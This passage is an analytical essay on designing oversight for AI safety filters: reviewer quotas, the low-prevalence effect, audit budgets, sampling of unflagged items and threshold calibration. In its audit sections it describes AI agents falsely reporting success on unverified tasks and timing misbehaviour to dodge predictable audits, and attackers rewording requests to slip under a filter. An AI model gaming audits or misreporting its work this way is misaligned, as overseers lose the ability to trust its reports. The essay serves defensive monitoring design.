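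*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that some doctors stop reading alerts. In a survey at a Japanese university hospital, 55% of 150 doctors and dentists agreed that they sometimes dismiss alerts without examining them. Only a quarter of the staff responded, and those annoyed by alerts may have been more likely to respond. The hospital then removed two types of alert that had interrupted prescribing about 13,000 times a month. Prescribing hardly changed, so those alerts had probably had little effect. But the researchers didn't measure whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts, which an operator considering a lower quota would want to know.

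### What a quota can do for reviewers

If a high volume of flags makes reviewers less careful, they can catch more harm when they are sent fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews. Each review after that lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a test set of 125 agent actions, sending every action to the reviewer lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions lets through 42%. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people.

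The figures from Anthropic's testers allow a rough calculation for the running example. With a quota of 10,000 flags, 21 reviewers read about 476 each per day. If they recognise 17% of harmful items among their first 50 flags and 5% after that, and the flags arrive in random order, they find about 46 of the 741 harmful items in the queue. Cutting the quota to 1,050 flags, or 50 per reviewer, leaves only about 410 harmful items in the queue, but the reviewers find 17% of them, or about 70.

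The smaller quota leads reviewers to find more harmful items only if the long queue causes the decline in the share they recognise. If they would recognise 17% of harmful items however many flags they read, they would find 126 with the larger quota and still only 70 with the smaller one. Professional reviewers should do far better than testers clicking through prompts, but the operator would still have to measure how quickly their attention falls to choose between the quotas.

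The quota doesn't determine the initial 17% in either case. That figure depends on whether reviewers understand the flag, have time to check it and have reason to think it might be right. A quota can give them more time, but only if the operator doesn't cut the review team to match.

A quota also doesn't protect reviewers' trust when harm becomes rare, because the filter fills the queue with false alarms. If only 10 harmful items arrived each day, the operator could treat the quota as a maximum and also require a precision of at least 7%. The filter would then raise about 18 flags a day, of which about one would be harmful, while the full queue would contain seven or eight harmful items. Reviewers who recognised only 17% of the harmful items in the full queue would find about as many as perfect reviewers of the short queue, but they would have to read more than 500 times as many flags.

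## Do reviewers miss harm because it is rare?

Even a rested reviewer with few flags to read may miss harm if hardly any of the flags contain it. People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of searched items that contain a target, and among a filter's flags that share is the filter's precision. The choice of threshold affects precision, so it may also affect how much harm reviewers recognise.

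The best-known measurement comes from Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which people looked for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Experts show the effect at work too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. They missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session, according to HealthManagement's *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* (2013). The session probably differed from clinical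 work in other ways, such as having fewer interruptions, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

### A stricter standard or a shorter search

Psychologists have proposed two main reasons why people miss rare targets. People may demand stronger evidence before they say they have found one, or they may stop looking sooner.

To measure the standard of evidence, researchers treat a person much like the filter in the running example, with a threshold on how suspicious an item looks. They calculate two numbers from the person's catch rate and false-alarm rate:

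sensitivity *d′* = Φ⁻¹(catch rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

criterion *c* = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(catch rate) + Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity is how well the person can tell targets from everything else. The filter in the running example has a sensitivity of 3. The criterion is the person's threshold for saying yes, and a higher one is stricter.

Suppose a reviewer misses 7% of harmful items and wrongly confirms 7% of harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity of 2.95 and a criterion of 0. Suppose misses then rise to 30%. If the reviewer has only become stricter about confirming harm, wrong confirmations must fall to about 0.8%. If wrong confirmations stay at 7%, sensitivity has dropped to 2.0, and the reviewer has become worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones.

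When harm is rare, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible can reasonably require more evidence before flagging an item. At 1% prevalence, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.95 would make the fewest mistakes by missing 53% of the harmful items. But this reviewer treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm, while the operator's 1% cap on false alarms implies that a miss is 84 times as bad.

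People may also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that people's criterion and the time they took to decide that no target was there changed with prevalence. Their sensitivity and the time they took to report a target did not change. They concluded that prevalence affects both how much evidence people need and how long they search before giving up.

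A simpler explanation would be that people who keep giving the same answer become fast and careless. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this by putting targets in 98% of simulated bags. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, false alarms rose, but people did not get faster at saying a target was present, even though they said so almost every time.

Eye tracking gives more direct evidence. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, distinguish targets that people never looked at from targets they looked at but failed to recognise. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites studies in which radiologists never looked at the area around more than a third of the cancers they missed. The equivalent for a safety filter would be a reviewer skipping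 the part of a long transcript that contains a dangerous command.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose a third cause, mind wandering, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analysed results from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays of letters, with targets in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. A model that predicted misses from mind wandering alone fitted the data at least as well as one that also included prevalence, while models without mind wandering fitted far worse.

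However, people whose minds wandered took longer to say that no target was there, whereas people answered faster when targets were rare. Mind wandering therefore doesn't explain the shorter searches. The study also relied on people's own reports and didn't manipulate their attention.

### Feedback can make the effect larger

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found, in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, that telling reviewers whether each decision was right may make the problem worse. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between searches at low prevalence (mostly 2% to 5%) and searches at 40% to 60%.

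The average criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, while sensitivity did not differ reliably. Feedback after every item increased this shift by 0.97 standard deviations. When targets are rare, almost all such feedback confirms that people were right to report no target, which probably strengthens their habit of reporting none. Feedback after each block of items had no reliable effect, but all six estimates of this effect came from one publication.

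The figure of 1.80 may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. That pattern can arise when small studies with weak results go unpublished, although Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a more likely explanation. They also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons for lack of data.

A safety filter's reviewers seldom get feedback, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how much they miss. Without feedback, the effect can even reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and co-authors in which people sorted items that differed by degree, such as more and less threatening faces. As threatening faces became rarer, people started to count milder ones as threatening. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines the role of feedback in these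 opposite results.

Deciding whether a comment is abusive is arguably more like sorting faces than like finding a gun in a bag. When abuse is rare, reviewers might therefore confirm more harmless flags instead of missing more harmful ones. That pattern is uncommon in visual search, though. Several studies without feedback found no reliable shift in either direction, and Dewis and colleagues, also without feedback, found more misses at low prevalence.

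False feedback can make people less strict. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, had 60 people without medical training search 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. They falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of cancers, twice as many as most people missed.

That group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, by 1.63 standard deviations, but it also raised more false alarms, by 1.29 standard deviations, and its sensitivity was no better. When Kunar and colleagues gave people false feedback about both kinds of error, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose. In another experiment, people missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task. An operator could use this remedy without lying to staff.

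### Planted test cases

Another remedy is to plant known targets among the real items so that reviewers see targets more often. Many countries require this in airport security. The screening system adds fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and notifies screeners immediately when they spot one.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea in four experiments with letters on a screen. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among similar L shapes in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. For half of the students, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays, which all contained a T and were followed by feedback. The other half saw 50 extra displays in a single block, 25 of which contained a T. Both groups caught more of the Ts in the regular displays than they did without the extra displays. False alarms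 stayed below 2.2%.

In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied which letter they planted. The benefit depended on how often they planted the matching letter:

| Share of planted targets that matched the real target | Average gain in catch rate, in standard deviations of the gain |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
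| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested why. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, even though they did not inspect more shapes before giving up.

The fourth experiment, with 81 students, compared planted targets with and without feedback. Overall, planting raised the catch rate from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 1.8%. For the letter planted most often, the catch rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. This gain occurred even without feedback, which suggests that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common.

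Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found a larger drawback on a harder task. In the Australian programme they studied, two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe asked whether it would be better to have one person read each image and spend the time saved on planted cases. They told participants in advance about the planted cases, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%.

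With letters as targets, planting seemed to raise the catch rate, and there was weak evidence that sensitivity improved. With blurred discs that resembled tumours, the catch rate again seemed to rise, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with two readers. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their participants were mostly students, with only 14 initial readers in each experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

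The two studies may disagree about false alarms because their tasks differ in difficulty. A T is easy to recognise once a person looks at it, so the main problem is finding it. A blurred disc can remain doubtful after a careful look, so a reviewer who becomes more willing to say yes will wrongly confirm more harmless cases. Many flagged prompts are doubtful in the same way. Planted cases are more likely to help without adding many false alarms when the harm is plain but easy to overlook, such as a command to delete a database in the middle of a long transcript.

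An operator can also select reviewers who are good at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested 141 students and found that five measures explained more than half of the variation in their performance with rare targets. One measure was how well they did when half of the displays contained a target, which takes far less time to test. Students who searched longer also tended to find more rare targets, so the best reviewers may not be the fastest.

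### The combined catch rate of filter and reviewer

If a flagged item goes through unless a reviewer confirms that it is harmful, then

combined catch rate = filter's catch rate × reviewers' catch rate on the harmful items it flags.

The miss rates that Wolfe and co-authors measured give a rough value for the second factor in the running example. Under the 5% miss cap, 1.1% of flags are harmful, which is close to the prevalence at which people missed 30% of targets. Under the 1% false-alarm cap, 7% are harmful, and a value between the measurements at 1% and 10% gives a miss rate of about 18%. The last row of the table adds the second automatic stage from the earlier example based on Claude Code's auto mode:

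| Rule | Flags a day for reviewers | Share of flags that are harmful | Harmful items flagged | Reviewers' assumed miss rate | Harmful items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10,000 flags | 10,000 | 7.4% | 741 | 18% | about 608 |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 10,740 | 7.0% | 750 | 18% | about 615 |
| Miss rate of 5% | about 88,550 | 1.1% | 950 | 30% | about 665 |
| Miss rate of 5% at first stage, then an automatic second stage | about 5,000 | 17% | 844 | 12% | about 740 |

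The catch rate falls from 95% to 66.5% under the miss cap and from 75% to 61.5% under the false-alarm cap. The miss cap's advantage shrinks from 200 harmful items a day to about 50. Reviewers still have to read about 77,800 more flags under the miss cap, or roughly 1,560 for each additional harmful item they recognise.

With a single filter, lowering the threshold soon stops helping. As the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 10%, the number of flags grows almost fivefold and the filter's own catch rate rises from 83% to 96%, but the combined rate stays between about 65% and 68%. The two-stage filter does better because it removes most false alarms before reviewers see them.

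These figures are only an illustration, because searching X-ray images differs from reviewing AI outputs. A reviewer reading a two-line prompt has little to search, and may be deciding how a policy applies. In Layman and Roden's experiment on security alarms, people on average caught a smaller share of attacks when attacks were rarer. The drop was about the size Wolfe's figures would suggest, but it could be due to chance.

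Multiplying the two rates also assumes that reviewers find all flagged harm equally easy to recognise. The filter scores the extra items that a lower threshold catches as closer to ordinary traffic. If they look more ordinary to people too, the miss cap would gain even less. Reviewers' mistakes can also depend on what the filter shows them. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) gave people computer prompts while they searched mammograms. People missed fewer cancers when the prompts marked them correctly and more when the prompts did not. A filter that highlights the wrong passage in a transcript might lead a reviewer to overlook the dangerous one.

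The combined rate may change with how common harm is, even under the false-alarm cap. If harmful items rise to 20,000 a day, 60% of flags under the cap are harmful. If reviewers miss 7% of those harmful items, the combined rate is about 70%, provided there are enough reviewers to read all 24,800 flags. Under the quota, 91% of flags are harmful but the filter catches only 45% of the harm, so the same 7% miss rate gives a combined rate of about 42%. If harm falls to 10 items a day, fewer than one flag in 1,000 is harmful under either rule. Reviewers would then probably miss more than 30% of the harmful items flagged, and the combined rate would be below about 52%.

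A particular kind of harm can be rare even in a queue that contains plenty of harm. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If 10 of the 741 harmful items under the quota concern biological weapons, that kind of harm makes up only 0.1% of the queue, although 7.4% of the queue is harmful.

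Planting about 90 realistic examples a day would raise the share of biological weapons cases to 1%. If the planted cases counted towards the quota, they would displace the 90 lowest-scoring flags, of which only about one would be harmful.

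## How should a fixed checking budget be spent?

An audit budget is the number of items that people or costly models can check in a period. In the running example, the operator has so far used the whole budget of 10,000 checks a day on the highest-scoring items. No other choice finds more harm, but the operator learns nothing about the 990,000 unchecked items. To find out what the filter misses, the operator has to check some items that the filter rates as harmless.

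### Highest scores, random items or a mixture

Suppose, for simplicity, that reviewers recognise every harmful item they read. The operator could divide the 10,000 checks in several ways:

| How the operator spends 10,000 checks | Harmful items found among the highest scores | Harmful items found at random |
|---|---|---|
| All on the highest scores | 741 | 0 |
| 9,000 on the highest scores, 1,000 at random from the rest | 727 | 0.3 |
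| 5,000 on the highest scores, 5,000 at random from the rest | 647 | 1.8 |
| All at random | 0 | 10 |

Checking at random is a very poor way to find harm. But moving the first 1,000 checks from the lowest-scoring flags to random samples reduces catches by only 14 a day, because nearly all of those flags are false alarms. Moving 5,000 reduces catches by about 92 a day.

Research on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI models safely even if they are working against their developers, also fixes the share of outputs that trusted people may check. Hua, Baskerville and colleagues (2025) allocate such a budget according to likelihood ratios in *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety*. When harm is rare, this budget, like any quota, is in effect a cap on the false-alarm rate.

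A different approach is to check the decisions the filter is least sure of. Hu tested this on six general-purpose language models acting as moderators. Their average error rate was about 26% across all decisions. If people review the half of the decisions in which a model is least confident, the average error rate on the other half is about 15%. Reviewing a random half would leave it at about 26%, because the remaining decisions would be no easier than the ones people reviewed.

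The benefit depends on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, while OLMo-2-7B's was still 24.7% after people had taken on half of its work. For all six models, the probability the model assigned to its answer predicted errors better than the confidence it stated on a scale from 1 to 10.

About half of Hu's test items are harmful, so many of the least certain decisions have mid-range scores, and checking only the highest scores would waste effort on obvious cases. When harm is rare, checking the least certain decisions and checking the highest scores select almost the same items. In the running example, an item has an even chance of being harmful only at a score of 3.80. If the scores are calibrated, the 10,000 least certain decisions are the 10,000 highest-scoring items, except for about a dozen that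 score so high that they are almost certainly harmful.

### Estimating what the filter misses

When reviewers check the 9,000 highest-scoring items, the filter misses 273 harmful items among the 991,000 it doesn't flag. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged items contains 0.28 harmful items on average, so reviewers would find one every three or four days.

The estimate from a single day is therefore almost useless. The reviewers find nothing on 76% of days, which suggests that the filter misses nothing. When they find one harmful item, scaling up from the sample gives 991 missed items, more than three times the true number. When a random sample of *n* items contains no harmful ones, the usual 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 checks. Even this limit is loose, because it allows about 2,970 missed items, which would make the filter's catch rate 20% instead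 of 73%.

Random checks are much better at revealing large failures. Suppose a new kind of attack adds 5,000 harmful items a day, all scoring below 0.5. None would enter the high-score queue, so the reviewers' results there would look normal. The 1,000 random checks would find about five of them on the first day.

Stratified sampling gives a better estimate from the same number of checks. The operator divides the unflagged items into bands by score and samples at random within each band, checking a larger share of the bands where harm is more likely:

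| Score | Unflagged items | Harmful items among them | Checks | Harmful items found, on average | Items that each check represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.4 | 58,700 | 206 | 400 | 1.4 | 147 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 241,500 | 61 | 400 | 0.1 | 604 |
| Below 0.5 | 690,800 | 6 | 200 | 0.002 | 3,454 |

These checks find about 1.5 harmful items a day, five times as many as a simple random sample. The operator can't just multiply that number by a thousand, because the checks are no longer spread evenly. Each harmful item has to count for as many items as its check represents:

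estimated misses = sum over bands of (items in band / checks in band) × harmful items found in band.

This estimate is right on average however the operator divides the checks among the bands, as long as every band gets some and the operator picks randomly within each band. A bad division only makes the estimate noisier.

In the running example, the daily estimate has a standard deviation of about 300 with stratified sampling and 520 with simple random sampling. Both are larger than the 273 misses the operator is trying to count, so the operator has to average the estimates over many days. Reducing the standard deviation of that average to a fifth of the true number takes about 30 days with stratified sampling and 91 with simple random sampling. If traffic changes during that time, the result is an average over conditions that may no longer hold.

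Stratified sampling is worse at finding unknown attacks. The new attack with scores below 0.5 falls in the band that gets only 200 checks. Those checks would find an average of 1.4 of its items a day instead of five, and would find none on about one day in four. An operator who cares more about finding unknown attacks than about measuring the miss rate exactly should leave more checks in the lowest band.

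### Searching for rare cases

An operator who wants examples of missed harm, perhaps to retrain the filter, can search for them directly. OpenAI uses LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) to pick out valuable data for safety evaluations. LASER combines reasoning models with logistic classifiers. These classifiers are simple models that compute a probability from an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text.

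This is probably a cascade, in which the reasoning model reads only what the classifier picks out. The word "recursively" suggests that the reasoning model's verdicts from each round help train the classifier for the next.

A search can find far more harmful items than sampling can, but it can't measure a miss rate on its own. Suppose a search narrows the unflagged items to a pool of 2,000 that contains 100 of the 273 harmful items the filter missed. Checking a random 1,000 items in that pool would find about 50 harmful ones and give a good estimate of the 100, but it would provide no information about the 173 outside the pool. The operator can find more harmful items and still estimate the miss rate by treating the pool as one more band in a stratified sample and continuing to check some items from the other bands.

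The search works better if it uses different evidence from the filter. If both judge a request by its wording, a disguised request may escape both. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) uses reasoning models to look for signs of a model's misbehaviour in users' responses. A user's complaint that an agent deleted the wrong folder is useful evidence even if the agent's commands looked routine. Users' responses are less useful when the user wanted the harm, because someone who asks for help with a weapon and gets it has no reason to complain.

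### Audits that people respond to

The cases so far assume that checking doesn't affect how many items are harmful. But audits can also deter people from causing harm. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this by modeling applicants who may lie to an authority, for instance by hiding savings to qualify for a benefit.

Each applicant belongs to a category that only the applicant knows, and claims to belong to some category *k*. The authority pays out pay(*k*) and audits a share *p*(*k*) of the claims to that category. An audit always exposes a false claim, which then costs the applicant a penalty, pen(*k*), at least as large as the payment. An honest applicant gets the payment for the true category, while the expected gain from falsely claiming *k* is

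pay(*k*) − *p*(*k*) × pen(*k*).

The authority announces the audit shares in advance, and the applicants respond to them. There may be several equilibria, which are stable outcomes where no applicant would gain by changing their claim. Das and colleagues assume the applicants settle on the one that is worst for the authority.

In their example, two equally common categories pay 1 and 2, and a false claim to the higher one costs the applicant 4 if an audit exposes it. If the authority audits a share *p* of the higher claims, an applicant from the lower category gets 1 by being honest and an average of 2 − 4*p* by lying, so lying pays only when *p* is below a quarter. At 24% everyone claims the higher payment, and at 26% nobody lies. Each audit costs the authority 1, and its net benefit per applicant jumps from about 0.25 to almost 1.9 as *p* passes a quarter.

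A small increase in auditing can therefore have no effect or a large one, depending on the starting rate. At exactly a quarter, applicants from the lower category are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and in the worst case they all lie. The authority has to audit slightly more than a quarter to prevent this, but any rate above a quarter could be lowered a little and still work, so no exact optimum exists.

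### When the audit budget is too small

With a fixed budget, the share of claims that the authority can audit depends on how many people make them. Das and colleagues show that the budget is too small to rule out general lying if it is no more than

number of applicants × (highest payment − second-highest payment) / penalty for a false claim to the highest payment.

With 1,000 applicants in the example, this is 1,000 × (2 − 1) / 4, or 250 audits. With that many audits or fewer, everyone claiming the highest payment is a stable outcome under every audit policy within the budget. The authority then does best to use all its audits on those claims, but they only collect penalties and don't deter anyone.

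Suppose the authority can carry out 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the higher payment and the authority can audit 40% of them, well above the quarter needed to deter lying. If all 1,000 people claim it, the authority can audit only 20% of them, and people gain by lying. Both outcomes are stable. Each additional false claim makes the others less likely to be audited. A filter with a fixed intervention quota has the same weakness when harm becomes common.

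When the budget is above the limit, the authority can prevent this. Das and colleagues construct a policy that moves all audits to the highest claims as soon as too many people make them, and show that people then no longer gain by lying. They also give a fast algorithm for finding the best policy, which works if penalties don't grow proportionally faster than payments. Under that condition, the authority does as well in the worst equilibrium as it would if it could choose the equilibrium.

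The limit also implies that raising the penalty from 4 to 8 cuts the number of audits needed from 250 to 125. Many AI services can't raise the penalty much, because they can do little to a user except close an account. If the operator in the running example assigned all 10,000 checks at random, each harmful request would have a 1% chance of being checked. A user would be deterred only if the penalty for being caught were more than 100 times the benefit of the request, and someone who can open a new account in a minute loses very little when one is closed.

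The model also assumes that everyone knows the audit shares and calculates correctly, which is more realistic for tax advisers than for most chatbot users. It's unclear whether an AI agent would respond to audits at all. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two language models and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often they completed their tasks. The trials measured task completion, not honesty, so they are only indirect evidence about audits.

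### Why predictable audits lose their force

In Das and colleagues' model, the authority publishes its audit shares, but the audits still work because no applicant knows whose claim the authority will pick. Audits stop being effective when people can tell which items the operator won't check.

The best policies in the model make every tempting lie equally unattractive. If *u* is what a liar can expect to gain, the authority audits a share

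*p*(*k*) = (pay(*k*) − *u*) / pen(*k*)

of the claims to category *k*. Suppose a third category pays 3, with a penalty of 5. To keep the gain from any lie down to 1, the authority must audit 25% of the claims that pay 2 and 40% of those that pay 3. If it audits only 10% of the claims that pay 2, liars can expect 1.6 from them. They all move to that category, and the audits of the highest claims catch nobody.

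In Su's even simpler model, an AI agent earns a bonus for each success it reports. If nobody verifies the outcome, the agent always does best by reporting success. An agent that knows which tasks go unverified can report honestly on the others and still claim the bonus on every unverified task.

A filter that sends only the highest scores to reviewers leaves this kind of gap. Reviewers never check an item with a score of 2.2, however often the user sends similar ones. An attacker who can tell when the filter intervenes can reword a request until it passes. Silent review reveals less to the attacker than a block, because the attacker doesn't immediately see which version the filter flagged.

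Spreading 1,000 random checks over all 991,000 unflagged items hardly closes the gap, since each item then has a 0.1% chance of being checked. If the operator instead concentrates the checks on items scoring between 2.0 and 2.4, just under the threshold, the chance for those items rises to about 7%. A penalty of 15 times the gain is then enough to deter an attempt that scores in this range, compared with almost 1,000 times when the checks are spread evenly. Attackers could respond by aiming for scores below 2.0, but if each rewording makes a request less useful, the operator needs fewer checks there to deter them.

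Predictability also matters when the budget covers time. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, study teams of AI agents that build on one another's work, so that one bad output can spoil many later ones. Their system audits a fixed share of the agents' outputs in each round. It gives an output a weight of

rounds since the last audit of the agent that produced it × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it).

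An output with five others depending on it, from an agent last audited three rounds ago, has a weight of 3 × 6 = 18. The system then places its audits where they remove the greatest total weight of unchecked material from what later agents receive. The longer an agent goes without an audit, the more weight its outputs have, so the system is less likely to leave it unaudited indefinitely.

On a set of coordination tasks, the agents scored 0.82 when nothing was wrong and 0.44 with corrupted agents in the team. BRA-Audit brought the score back to 0.82. The most accurate alternative, in which agents debate each answer, reached 0.87 but used 76,100 tokens (the units of text that models process), compared with 54,500 for BRA-Audit. Across all tests, BRA-Audit used 17.2% to 40.6% fewer tokens than methods that audit heavily.

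But these corrupted agents don't respond to the audit schedule. Wang and colleagues call any agent that passes on bad information "malicious", even if it has only made a mistake. Since the system always picks the audits its formula ranks highest, an agent that knew the formula and which agents depended on which could work out when it could misbehave without being audited. Choosing some audits at random would make that harder, though it would slightly reduce efficiency.

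### Setting the rate and letting the thresholds follow

Robotics has a well-tested example of a quota on human attention. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains robots to imitate a person who can take over the controls when the robot needs help. Earlier methods required the designer to tune several thresholds by hand. With ThriftyDAgger, the designer chooses the share of time steps in which the robot may ask for help, and the method determines when it asks.

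The robot asks for help when its situation is new to it or when it is likely to fail. To measure how new a situation is, the method trains several copies of the robot's control program on different samples of the data and checks how much their actions disagree. A separate model estimates the robot's chance of completing the task. A robot holding a ring against the edge of a peg may need help even if it has been in that position many times.

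For a target of 1%, each threshold is the value that the robot's past measurements exceeded 1% of the time, just as a filter's quota sets its threshold from recent scores. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, novelty triggered a takeover in 1.15% of time steps and risk in 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues consider both rates approximately within the budget, but together they come to 1.94%, almost twice the target. The same would happen if an operator gave two filters a quota of 1% each and sent everything either one flagged to the same reviewers.

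After training, the robot had to do the task on its own:

| Method | Who decides when the person takes over | Successes in 100 attempts | Takeovers per training attempt | Human actions per training attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | The robot, at a set rate | 73 | 0.88 | 43.6 |
| HG-DAgger | The person, who watches throughout | 57 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| LazyDAgger | The robot, with hand-tuned thresholds | 48 | 1.46 | 13.2 |

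With only one of its two signals, ThriftyDAgger succeeded 49 times. The quota didn't limit how much work people did (last column). ThriftyDAgger interrupted people less often than the other methods, but each takeover lasted much longer, so people did more than twice as much work. Hoque and colleagues argue that interruptions are the main burden when switching attention is slow. But a review team that spends most of its time reading would do better to set its quota in hours than in flags.

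Interruptions seemed to matter in a small user study where ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for the next best methods, and the players found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, object to fixing the rate in advance because a robot with a preset rate keeps asking for help with things it has already learned. Their method, AIM, trains a model to predict when the robot's action will differ from the expert's, and it predicts fewer differences as the robot improves. In a simple driving test, AIM asked for help only near traffic cones and a roadblock, while ThriftyDAgger also asked on straight road.

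After 2,000 steps of expert help in a harder driving simulator, cars trained with AIM completed 82% of their trips, compared with 58% for those trained with ThriftyDAgger. The expert completed 84%. The expert was itself a trained program, so the experiment provides no evidence about human supervisors.

The results are weaker evidence against a fixed rate than they first appear. AIM also sets its threshold by a quantile, the top 5% of its scores, although it recalculates the scores and the threshold as the robot learns. In the driving simulator, the expert was in control for 24% of the steps with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger, so AIM's success there didn't come from using less help overall. In a second test, where a program had to find its way through four rooms, AIM used help on 9% of steps, compared with 27% for ThriftyDAgger, and had a higher success rate.

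AIM's scores may matter more than its changing rate. When Cai and colleagues removed the part of the training that lets AIM anticipate mistakes, its success rate in the driving simulator fell to 57%, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's.

The quota can also change over time. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower rate at night, when fewer people are available, and a higher rate during training than afterwards, when there is less need for review. A safety filter may need more review just when fewer reviewers are available, because attackers may prefer the hours when the fewest people are on duty.

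## How can a limit on false alarms be guaranteed?

In the running example, the operator knows the exact distribution of harmless scores, as the Neyman-Pearson lemma assumes, and can therefore calculate that a 1% cap on false alarms puts the threshold at 2.33. A real operator has only a sample of items known to be harmless.

Choosing the lowest threshold at which the filter flags no more than 1% of the sample does not guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1% or less. With a sample of 1,000 harmless items, ten score above that threshold, and the filter's actual false-alarm rate exceeds 1% for about 58% of such samples.

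Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed by simulation that a threshold can meet a false-alarm limit on a sample but exceed it on the distribution the sample came from. They drew 1,000 items from two normal distributions with means 0 and 2, and chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the items from the distribution with mean 0. They repeated this 1,000 times, and only about half of the thresholds had a false-alarm rate below 5% on the full distribution. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the sample, did no better.

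The true rate can exceed the limit by chance. If a sample happens to contain fewer high scores than usual, the threshold ends up too low. The operator can't see this in the sample, because the threshold was chosen to make the rate there 1%. A larger sample makes the overshoot smaller but hardly less frequent. With 10,000 items, the true rate still exceeds the limit slightly more than half the time.

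### Exchangeability

A threshold can also fail because future traffic differs from the sample. All the guarantees in this section assume that it doesn't, and the weakest form of that assumption is exchangeability. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) call random variables exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution. For a filter, this means that the calibration items and a future harmless item could swap places without changing any probabilities. The future item's score is then equally likely to have any rank among all the scores, from lowest to highest.

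Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Random draws without replacement from a fixed collection are also exchangeable, even though each draw slightly affects the next. An operator who picks calibration items at random from one day's harmless traffic can therefore treat them as exchangeable with the rest of that day's harmless traffic, but not necessarily with next month's.

The assumption is easy to break by accident. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConformalGuard*, a study of email filters, that confirmed harmless examples are not a random sample, partly because the system cleared some of them automatically. Suppose the operator in the running example builds a calibration set only from items that scored below 2.33. The top 1% of those scores begins at 2.06, and a threshold set there has a true false-alarm rate of 2%. If the operator repeats this with items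 that scored below the new threshold, the rate rises to 3%.

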